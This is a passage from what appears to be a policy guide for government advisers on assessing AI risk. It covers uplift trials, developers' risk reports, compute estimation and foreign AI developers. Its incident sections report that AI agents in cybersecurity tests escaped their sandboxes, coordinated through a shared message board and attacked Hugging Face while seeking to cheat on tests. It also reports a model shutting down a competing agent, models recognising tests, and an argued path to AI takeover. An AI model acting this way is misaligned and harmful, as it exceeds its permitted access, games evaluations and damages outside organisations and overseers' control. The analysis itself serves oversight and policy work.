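Multiplying the figures works only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose one group in five is highly skilled. Skilled groups have a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards and a 21% chance of completing the work. For the other groups, the chances are 15% and 1%. The averages across all groups are 30% and 5%, as in the table, and multiplying them suggests that 1.5% of groups manage both. The true share is 3.9%, because most groups that get past the safeguards are skilled. The yearly risk is then 0.31% rather than 0.12%. The adviser should have asked how often groups that have already got past the safeguards complete the work, which is 13% of the time.

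Safeguards can also fail together. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test ran without the automatic reviewer of agents' actions, the system that monitors models' reasoning, or the instructions and software that restrain the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had all three but had not extended them to this test, so multiplying their failure rates would have given a tiny number irrelevant to the actual risk.

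Links between steps can lower the risk too. A model that finds flaws for attackers also finds them for defenders, who may repair them first. Each chain covers only one route to harm, and ten separate routes with a risk of 0.12% each give a total risk of about 1.2%.

### Misuse: evidence from uplift trials

The best evidence on the technical step comes from uplift trials, which compare how people perform with and without a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave some participants access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and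 OpenAI, and gave the rest access to the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Staff judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with models did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. They also tended to get further through the procedures before failing. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

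So the headline result, no significant difference, is weaker than it sounds. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people succeeded that a trial like this would have detected a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks only about 36% of the time. The pooled estimate is more useful to an adviser because it puts a rough ceiling on the effect. In the worked example, a group with a 2% chance of completing the work without the model would have about a 2.8% chance with it, or 5.2% at the top of the range. That would rule out the 50% in the table, but only for novices using mid-2025 models.

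AISI had found that models greatly improved novices' odds of *writing* a feasible laboratory protocol. But carrying one out takes practical skill, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Many participants may also have used the models badly, as two in five never uploaded an image. However, heavier users didn't do noticeably better.

Advisers would be wrong to use this trial to reassure a minister about a December 2026 model. Participants had access to models that are now more than a year old, and to GPT-5 only in the last few weeks of the trial. They had no specialised biology software or experienced colleague. In other ways the trial was easier than reality, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst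 case.

More recent evidence is worrying, but less of it is public. In October 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the statement, which gives no sample sizes or success rates. An adviser should ask Anthropic for both, and for the participants' skill level, because a model that helps novices only a little could be much more useful to a trained biologist who can spot its mistakes.

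### Loss of control: developers' risk reports

Because nobody can run a trial in which some companies lose control of their models, governments rely on arguments that developers write and, increasingly, on outsiders who check them. In an assessment published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk, the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The assessment covered Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model called Model 2. ITmedia, in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, reported that the evidence included a controlled test in which Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent.

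Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on a chain of claims, each with a stated likelihood. It says models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without their overseers noticing. It rates undetected, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely". If such misalignment does exist, the company's protections are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The low risk rating therefore depends mostly on the first two claims.

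Those claims are linked like the steps in the worked example. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognises a test could hide both its abilities and its aims, and both claims would then fail. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In one study in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the models that thought most about how testers would score them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

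In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

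The reason for agreement matters more to a minister than the agreement itself, because reassurance based on good safeguards might last for several generations of models, while reassurance based on limited capability expires as models improve. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3 between mid-July and early December. The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, also describes capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". An adviser who quotes the July finding in a December briefing should check whether the main reason for it still holds.

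Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions.

METR had much better access for a second review, of the risks from AI that speeds up AI research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that the company's progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but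 found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Officials who can store secrets safely should ask to see the redacted evidence.

METR's earlier work suggests that it doesn't simply approve whatever it reviews. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". METR has also compared companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But METR can examine only what the companies let it see, and no law guarantees it access.

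Companies' financial filings are another source of information, because investors can sue over misleading ones. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* describes the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October before its planned share sale. In the filing, Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. An adviser can compare this with the company's claims about monitoring and ask which deployments the monitoring does not cover.

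### What the 2026 incidents showed

Several times in 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests acted against real organisations. In a case involving OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the shared message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

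Anthropic's four incidents had a simpler cause. An outside partner had misconfigured the tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online. AISI's *Incident Report* describes another incident, in which AISI had deliberately given models internet access and turned off some safety filters, and the agents then took sustained action against real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports 19 such actions in 122 attempts at two tests. The actions failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm.

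| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | First warning sign on 12 May; attack on Hugging Face from 11 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July | 10 weeks from the first sign; 10 days from the attack |
| Anthropic, first three | The earliest in April | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
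| Anthropic, fourth | January | 9 September | Seven to eight months |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July | By 5 August | About a week |

The April date comes from Trium Cyber's *When AI safety tests escape into the real world*.

The delays had different causes, which call for different remedies. At OpenAI, one team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. The people who handled a related security failure in early July did not know this, and they repaired the damaged software and restarted the tests. A shorter legal deadline for reporting would not have helped, because the information never reached anyone who would have filed a report. Anthropic did not know about its incidents until it searched its test records. The first search covered 141,000 records but missed some from tests with internet access, and staff noticed the gap only while preparing records for METR.

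Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. This is fairly strong evidence that not many serious incidents went undetected, but it is not conclusive, because Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million records an initial scan had flagged.

First accounts can be badly wrong about scale. On 27 July, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) described the work of a single agent. A month later, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that the attack was far larger than people had believed. Even the outside investigation was narrow. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studying one week of activity, and relied heavily on AI to read the records. They said they had kept in mind while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies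 from inviting investigators, but they stood by their conclusions.

These incidents establish some steps in a threat model for loss of control, but not others. They show that agents can break out of a test environment, that some will do so without a human telling them to, and that a leading company can take weeks to understand what is happening. They don't show how often agents would do this under normal safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The incidents also don't show that agents would resist being shut down, since OpenAI could still stop the runs.

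### Wider social effects

To judge whether AI is putting junior programmers out of work, advisers need statistics that track what people do with AI and what happens to them afterwards, and that include a comparison group. Effects like this build up across millions of ordinary uses and depend on how employers, schools and governments respond, so laboratory trials and incident reports cannot show them.

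Suppose unemployment among young programmers rises from 4% to 6% in cities where companies adopted AI early, and from 4% to 5.5% in similar cities where they didn't. AI probably explains about half a percentage point of the two-point rise. The comparison fails if the cities differ in some other way, or if companies everywhere cut hiring in anticipation of AI. Such data usually arrives months or years late, but many social harms also develop slowly enough for governments to adjust. Advisers should identify the harms that develop too quickly for that, such as a loss of trust in an election.

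A briefing should not combine these effects with the other two kinds of risk in a single score. A small loss for millions of people and a small chance of a catastrophe may have the same expected harm, but they require different remedies from different ministries.

### The dispute over catastrophic risk

"P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues against debating such numbers. Its two authors have spent much of their careers criticising environmental predictions of doom, and admit they have no special expertise in AI. They want people to examine how AI could actually lead to disaster and the mathematics behind each estimate. They think new risks and their remedies usually resemble old ones more than the people raising the alarm admit.

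The incidents are the best evidence for this view. Their causes were a misconfigured test, safeguards that nobody had turned on, and tasks that may have been impossible. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. Engineers can remove broken tasks, seal test environments and turn on monitoring without a theory of superintelligence. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

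Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation and former head of safety at CAISI, is far more worried by the same incident. In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues, in a personal capacity, that it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents lacked the ambition to take over completely and did not see humans as obstacles. He puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast as they can, and thinks an attempt could come as early as 2027. His main reason is that current training rewards high scores, and penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly, so a model with a clean record might be honest or might have learned not to get caught.

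A review that finds no problems should reassure advisers only to the extent that it was likely to find them. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and a review finds nothing. If the review would catch 90% of such models, the chance falls to 1.1%. If it would catch only 30%, the chance is still 7.2%. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that current reviews may be closer to the 30% case. The incidents also suggest this, since the public had heard of none of them before July 2026, although at least one dated from January.

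But this argument can't show that the danger is large. An argument that treats no evidence as reassuring can't treat any as alarming, so the 10% remains a guess. Christiano's 50% is a judgement too. Mother Jones describes the people who fear an imminent takeover as a small community whose premises remain hotly contested, and most of them expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. The sceptics are right that mundane mistakes caused the incidents, but such mistakes will recur, and more capable agents will be able to do more with them. Ministers have good reason to pay for better monitoring and containment now, though the evidence for any particular probability of takeover is much weaker.

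The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind, and whether they expect it to arrive before it is too late to act. A sceptic might be persuaded by agents that evade full safeguards for weeks, and someone who shares Christiano's fears might be reassured by reviews that reliably catch misaligned models. Developers can start measuring how reliable their reviews are now by training a few models with hidden faults and counting how many the reviewers find. An adviser who receives a clean review should ask for that catch rate and, if nobody has measured it, tell the minister so when reporting the result.

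## Counting compute, energy and other resources

The danger from a new capability depends partly on how many organisations could build a model with it and how many copies they could run. Compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, limits both. A minister who asks one company to postpone a release needs to know whether others could release something similar the same month. In an emergency, the government also needs to know which machines it could use and which it could order switched off.

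An inventory of resources helps the adviser answer such questions. Few decisions require the full inventory, so the adviser should start with the entries that could change the decision.

| Item | What to record | Main sources | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Type, number, owner and user | Company filings, customs data, analysts' estimates | Adding up chips of very different speeds |
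| Data centres | Location, operator and stage of construction | Satellite images, building permits | Counting planned buildings as working ones |
| Power | Capacity for the computing equipment and for the whole site | Air-quality permits, grid operators, visible cooling equipment | Confusing the two |
| Memory | Supply of the fast memory that sits beside each chip | Suppliers' filings | Assuming that chips are the bottleneck |
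| Cloud contracts | Who rents how much, for how long, and who has priority | Filings, announcements, direct requests | Crediting the owner with compute that a tenant uses |
| Staff | People who have trained large models or run large clusters | Surveys, interviews | Counting everyone with "AI" in their job title |
| The government's own resources | Machines and experts free for urgent work | Mandatory returns from departments | Counting machines that are already fully booked |

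### Where the numbers come from

Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation whose data the Federal Reserve (2026) uses, converts chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was most common in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million TPUv7s as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses speeds from specification sheets, which can differ from real performance.

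Chip makers rarely publish how many chips they sell, so analysts estimate the number from revenue. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts from AMD's statement that it earned more than $5 billion from AI chips in 2024, and puts the price of AMD's main model at $10,000 to $15,000. If AMD had sold only that model, $5 billion would mean 500,000 chips at the lower price and 333,000 at the higher one. Amazon makes chips mostly for its own data centres, so the figure for its Trainium2 is based instead on two large sites that held about 1.3 million of them, estimated to be roughly half the total.

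Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The Federal Reserve treats its figures for China as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Customs records also show where chips go, and it helps to compare both countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* considers this gap consistent with smuggling.

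Compulsory reports could replace some of this investigation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes a 2023 US rule, since revoked, that required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must document their compute and energy use and give the AI Office that documentation on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

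Chip ownership is a poor guide to who can train a frontier model, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
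| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that an adviser shouldn't tell a minister which was ahead. The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI's count from January 2026, puts the world's stock at more than 15 million, so the five developers were using roughly 40% at most. Much of the rest belongs to cloud companies that could rent it to a new competitor, which a government could miss if it watches only today's developers.

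### First estimate: the compute behind a training run

Take again the company that reports a 90-day run on 100,000 chips. Erben and colleagues give the formula for checking its figures:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of training × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish, so it is typically between 20% and 60%. With a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, which is close to an H100's when it works with 16-bit numbers, and utilisation of 35% instead of the earlier 40%, the sum is:

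100,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.35 = 2.7 × 10^26 operations (FLOP)

A total of 2.7 × 10^26 operations is 27 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 2.7 times California's 10^26. It is about half the 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run in its summary of published research. Newer runs may well be larger, but developers seldom publish the figures.

The adviser should then change one doubtful input at a time.

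| Change | Result | Above California's threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Utilisation is 20% | 1.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Utilisation is 60% | 4.7 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles their peak speed | 5.4 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Training took 30 days | 0.9 × 10^26 | No |
| Only 30,000 of the chips worked on this model | 0.8 × 10^26 | No |

Every result is above the EU threshold, so an EU adviser does not need a more precise estimate. A California adviser should ask how many of the chips were used for this model and for how long. Outsiders know less about utilisation than about any other input, but it would change the legal conclusion only if it were below 13%.

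Specification sheets can also lead to overestimates. Nvidia usually quotes speeds "with sparsity", which doubles the figure by assuming a shortcut that most training doesn't use. An adviser who used the H100's headline 8-bit speed for a 16-bit run would get about 1.1 × 10^27 operations, four times the correct figure.

Companies and officials may also disagree about which computing work to count. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Erben and colleagues would leave out failed experiments, which don't directly change the finished model. That is reasonable for measuring one model, but it is a poor way to measure a company's total compute, since Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on research and experiments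 rather than final training runs.

A second formula provides a check. For each token of training data, a model does about six operations per active parameter: two when it processes the token and four when it adjusts its weights. Training compute is therefore about 6 × active parameters × tokens. A model with 1.5 trillion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens would also need 2.7 × 10^26 operations. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, about 6% below a much more detailed calculation.

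Erben and colleagues want companies to report compute by both methods. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the study suggests treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. That limit leaves a lot of room for cheating. A company whose run used 2.7 × 10^26 operations could report 0.9 × 10^26 by one method, which is below California's threshold, and its two figures would differ by only a factor of three. The European Commission's guidelines are stricter, requiring estimates to be accurate within 30%, according to PPC Land. An adviser who finds a gap of more than a factor of two should ask for the computing logs.

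### Second estimate: chips from power

When a company won't say how many chips it has, the adviser can estimate the number from the site's electricity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated in August 2026, put the capacity of SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, at 946 megawatts of IT power, which means power for computing equipment, without cooling or lighting. The calculation has three steps:

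1. Divide by 1.14 to remove equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. This leaves 830 megawatts.
2. Find the power per chip. The company's filing for its share sale describes a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors using about 210 megawatts, or 1.9 kilowatts each, including their share of the server.
3. Divide 830 megawatts by 1.9 kilowatts. The answer is about 435,000 chips.

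The filing lists at least 440,000 processors across three phases of construction. The close match with the estimate mostly shows that the arithmetic is right, because Epoch AI used the same filing to arrive at 946 megawatts. The cooling equipment and gas turbines provide better checks. Epoch AI calculates that the cooling equipment visible at the site could support about 850 megawatts and the turbines about 900, which would mean 390,000 to 410,000 chips.

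*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Applying that margin to Colossus 2 gives a range of 310,000 to 610,000 chips. Cleanview, a commercial tracker, counts roughly 550,000, which is within that range.

Some errors are larger than the stated range. News stories often quote the power of a whole site, which Epoch AI puts at about 1.4 times its IT power, and using that figure here would give 40% too many chips. A GB200 is technically a pair of chips, but according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, companies that quote a number of GB200s usually mean single chips, so an adviser who assumed pairs would double the count. Epoch AI once misidentified a type of cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that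 much power.

Power is a worse guide to computing speed than to the number of chips. In November 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana had 1,037 megawatts of power and computing capacity equivalent to 818,000 H100s, while OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas had only 824 megawatts but the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s, because its chips do more computing per watt. *AI data centers updates* records that when Epoch AI revised its view of which chips were in a Huawei data centre in Wuhu, it cut its compute estimate from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 but left its power estimate almost unchanged.

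Estimates like these also go out of date within weeks. On 6 November, Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle. By the end of the month, Epoch AI ranked it first again, at 1,246 megawatts, or about 570,000 chips by the same arithmetic. A briefing should give the date of any such figure.

Epoch AI's August figure equated the site's chips to 1.1 million H100s. Even at that level, if all the chips worked on one model at 35% utilisation, they would pass the EU's legal threshold in about seven hours and California's in three days. Officials who first hear of a training run when it crosses a threshold would have little time to prepare for it.

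### How fast the world's capacity is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales mostly run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. The growth rate is more reliable than the level if the errors stay the same from year to year. The figures cover chips delivered, some of which will not be running yet.

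For a minister worried about automated hacking or lost jobs, the number of AI agents that the chips can run matters more than the number of chips. A model with 500 billion active parameters needs about 10^12 operations to process one token. An H100 running at 10% of its peak speed could therefore process about 100 tokens a second, enough for two agents at 50 tokens a second each. At that rate, Colossus 2, as it stood in August, could run about 2.2 million agents. The model size, the 10% and the 50 tokens are all assumptions, so the true number could easily be ten times higher or lower.

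The weakest of these assumptions is the 10%, because a chip running an agent often has to wait for its memory. Epoch AI therefore built an index that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. The 4.6 figure is less certain than the 2.6, because it depends on the same uncertain chip sales and also on a judgement about what a typical agent does. Capacity can also grow faster than the amount of finished work. If each job takes twice as many tokens as it did a year ago, 4.6 times the capacity can finish only 2.3 times as many jobs.

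### Why compute predicts capability imperfectly

Erben and colleagues show, with data from 231 language models, that more training compute reliably makes a model better at predicting the next token. Compute is less closely linked to useful abilities. It gives some idea of a model's average score over many tasks, but does not reliably predict its performance on any single task, such as finding a flaw in a hospital's software.

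**Better algorithms** weaken the link between compute and capability over time. Barnett estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At that rate, a year after a model is trained with 10^26 operations, developers could match its capability with between 1.7 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^25. The new model would fall outside California's law, and perhaps the EU's presumption.

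A model's training total doesn't include the compute used to run it. OpenAI's o1 was an early example of a model that gives better answers when it has longer to reason. A user with a large budget can therefore get more from a model than one would expect from its training compute.

In **distillation**, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Erben and colleagues would count the compute the large model uses to produce those answers but not the compute used to train it, so that the same training isn't counted again for every model that learns from it. Under this rule, however, a distilled model can be much more capable than other models with the same compute total.

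### The dispute over compute thresholds

Legislators chose compute thresholds because the alternatives looked worse. A developer can calculate the compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the model. And because compute is so expensive, small companies stay below the threshold and avoid the paperwork.

Some critics think the thresholds are too low. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10^26, because the current one covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 17 months, so the EU would soon have to raise the threshold again.

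Barnett, by contrast, would lower the threshold as algorithms improve. The California Legislature acknowledged the same problem when it passed SB 53, finding that models made by smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

These proposals move the threshold in opposite directions because they have different aims, and a single threshold can't serve both. To learn about new capabilities when they first appear, a regulator needs to follow the largest runs, so the threshold should rise. If the regulator wants to control everyone who has a certain capability, the threshold has to fall until it covers thousands of developers, and it eventually becomes unenforceable.

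Compute is still worth measuring, despite the more basic objection that regulators should measure only what a model can do. Capabilities are what matter, but tests of them come late, cost more and can miss abilities. EU law uses both measures. It treats a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing a systemic risk unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if it is equally capable. This seems the best use of a threshold, because officials can use it to choose which models to examine first, then decide what to do based on the examination.

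Companies can also find ways around any definition. The Commission normally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could use 8 × 10^25 operations, eight times the EU threshold, to modify the model in the first estimate without taking on a provider's duties. Erben and colleagues expect such gaps to keep appearing as training methods change. They suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute.

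### The government's own computing needs

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that governments and universities own a shrinking share of the world's AI supercomputers. However, no government needs a frontier-sized cluster to test frontier models through a developer's own service. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so a hundred runs at that price would cost about $17,000.

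A government institute needs its own machines for work that it can't send to a company, such as tests that use classified data, or experiments on an open-weight model that officials don't want the developer to know about. One of the largest open-weight models has a terabyte of weights, and holding them in memory takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Running many copies takes more chips. At two agents per H100, running 2,000 agents at once would take 1,000 H100s, or about 400 of the chips in Colossus 2. With cooling, those 400 would draw about 1.2 megawatts, roughly a thousandth of what Colossus 2 uses.

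The adviser should list each job with the chips, hours and security level it requires, and ask how much of that capacity would be free in an emergency. For example, a national supercomputer that climate scientists have booked until June would be little help in testing a model due out in March. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the law also calls for a public computing cluster, but the adviser should count that capacity only once the cluster is running. Testing also requires engineers to run the machines and specialists to design the tests.

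### What a state with little compute should count

Most countries will never train a frontier model, and an inventory of their chips would be short and not very useful. Even a long inventory could overstate the computing power a government can use. Malaysia has large data centres in Johor, but how much of their capacity its government could use in a crisis depends on the owners, their tenants and the contracts between them. Countries that won't train frontier models should assess their access to AI and what they would lose without it.

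| What to count | How to find out | A decision it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Public services that depend on a foreign model | Survey ministries, hospitals and banks | Which services need a backup |
| How long each could run if the supplier cut it off | Switch the model off for a day in a planned exercise | How much to spend on that backup |
| Contract terms on notice, price rises and priority in a shortage | Read the contracts | Whether to negotiate jointly with other states |
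| Chips in the country that could run an open-weight model | Ask universities, telephone companies and data-centre operators | Whether to buy chips or reserve some of theirs |
| Spare electricity and grid connections | Ask the grid operator | Whether to invite a data centre, and what to ask for in return |
| People who could install, test and repair a model | Survey employers and universities | Whether to train staff before buying machines |

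Suppose a tax office uses a foreign model to answer 100,000 letters a day, and the supplier can end the contract with 30 days' notice. If staff need 90 days to move to an open-weight model, the office could face a 60-day gap and a backlog of six million letters. Preparing the move in advance or negotiating 90 days' notice would close that gap without new chips. If the country has no chips that could run the replacement, the adviser can recommend reserving some from a neighbouring country, provided the contract specifies which country has priority when both need them.

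## Assessing foreign AI developers

American officials who oppose slowing AI development often cite China as the reason, as Scott Kupor did when the Super Intelligence Force began work. To check that argument, an adviser needs to know what Chinese developers can build, how fast they are improving, and how much of their progress comes from copying American models. Chinese companies are unlikely to answer an American information request, so the adviser must rely mostly on outside evidence.

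| Evidence | What it can answer | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of released models | What anyone can do with them today | Developers may have better ones |
| Technical papers | Model size, training methods and chips | Companies choose what to publish |
| Chip supply | How large a model a company could train | Rented and smuggled chips are hard to count |
| Hiring and pay | Whether a company attracts skilled researchers | A few famous names can look like a trend |
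| State policy | What the government wants | Readers mistake plans for results |
| Intelligence | Unreleased models, military use and theft | Coverage is patchy, and outsiders can't check it |

Tests provide the firmest evidence. Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models' weights, so CAISI can run those models on its own servers without anyone's permission. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the testers reproduced two of the developer's published scores to rule out mistakes in their own set-up that would make the model look weak.

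Papers help analysts estimate training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. It estimates 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, but labels that figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index less than six months later and, if both estimates are right, used about an eleventh of the compute. An adviser who had looked only at chips would have underestimated Moonshot.

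More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But many of them work in the United States. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian also warns against treating Beijing's plans as achievements. China's latest five-year plan puts AI first among frontier technologies, which is good evidence of the Communist Party's priorities but not of what Chinese companies can do.

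Intelligence agencies have to supply most of the remaining information. NSPM-11, a 2026 presidential memorandum, orders American agencies to give priority to foreign AI. The public *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* combines the insights of all the agencies. An agreed text can hide disagreements, so an adviser with clearance should also ask for the separate assessments behind the report's judgements on China.

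### How to compute a gap in months

The usual way to measure how far a Chinese model trails American ones is to find the first American model that scored at least as well and count the months between the two releases. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first American model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out five months earlier, on 18 November 2025.

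A small error in the score can greatly change that answer. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150.0. If Epoch AI's score for Kimi K2.6 were 1.6 points too high, the matching model would be GPT-5 and the gap would be more than eight months. An error of that size is quite possible, because the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

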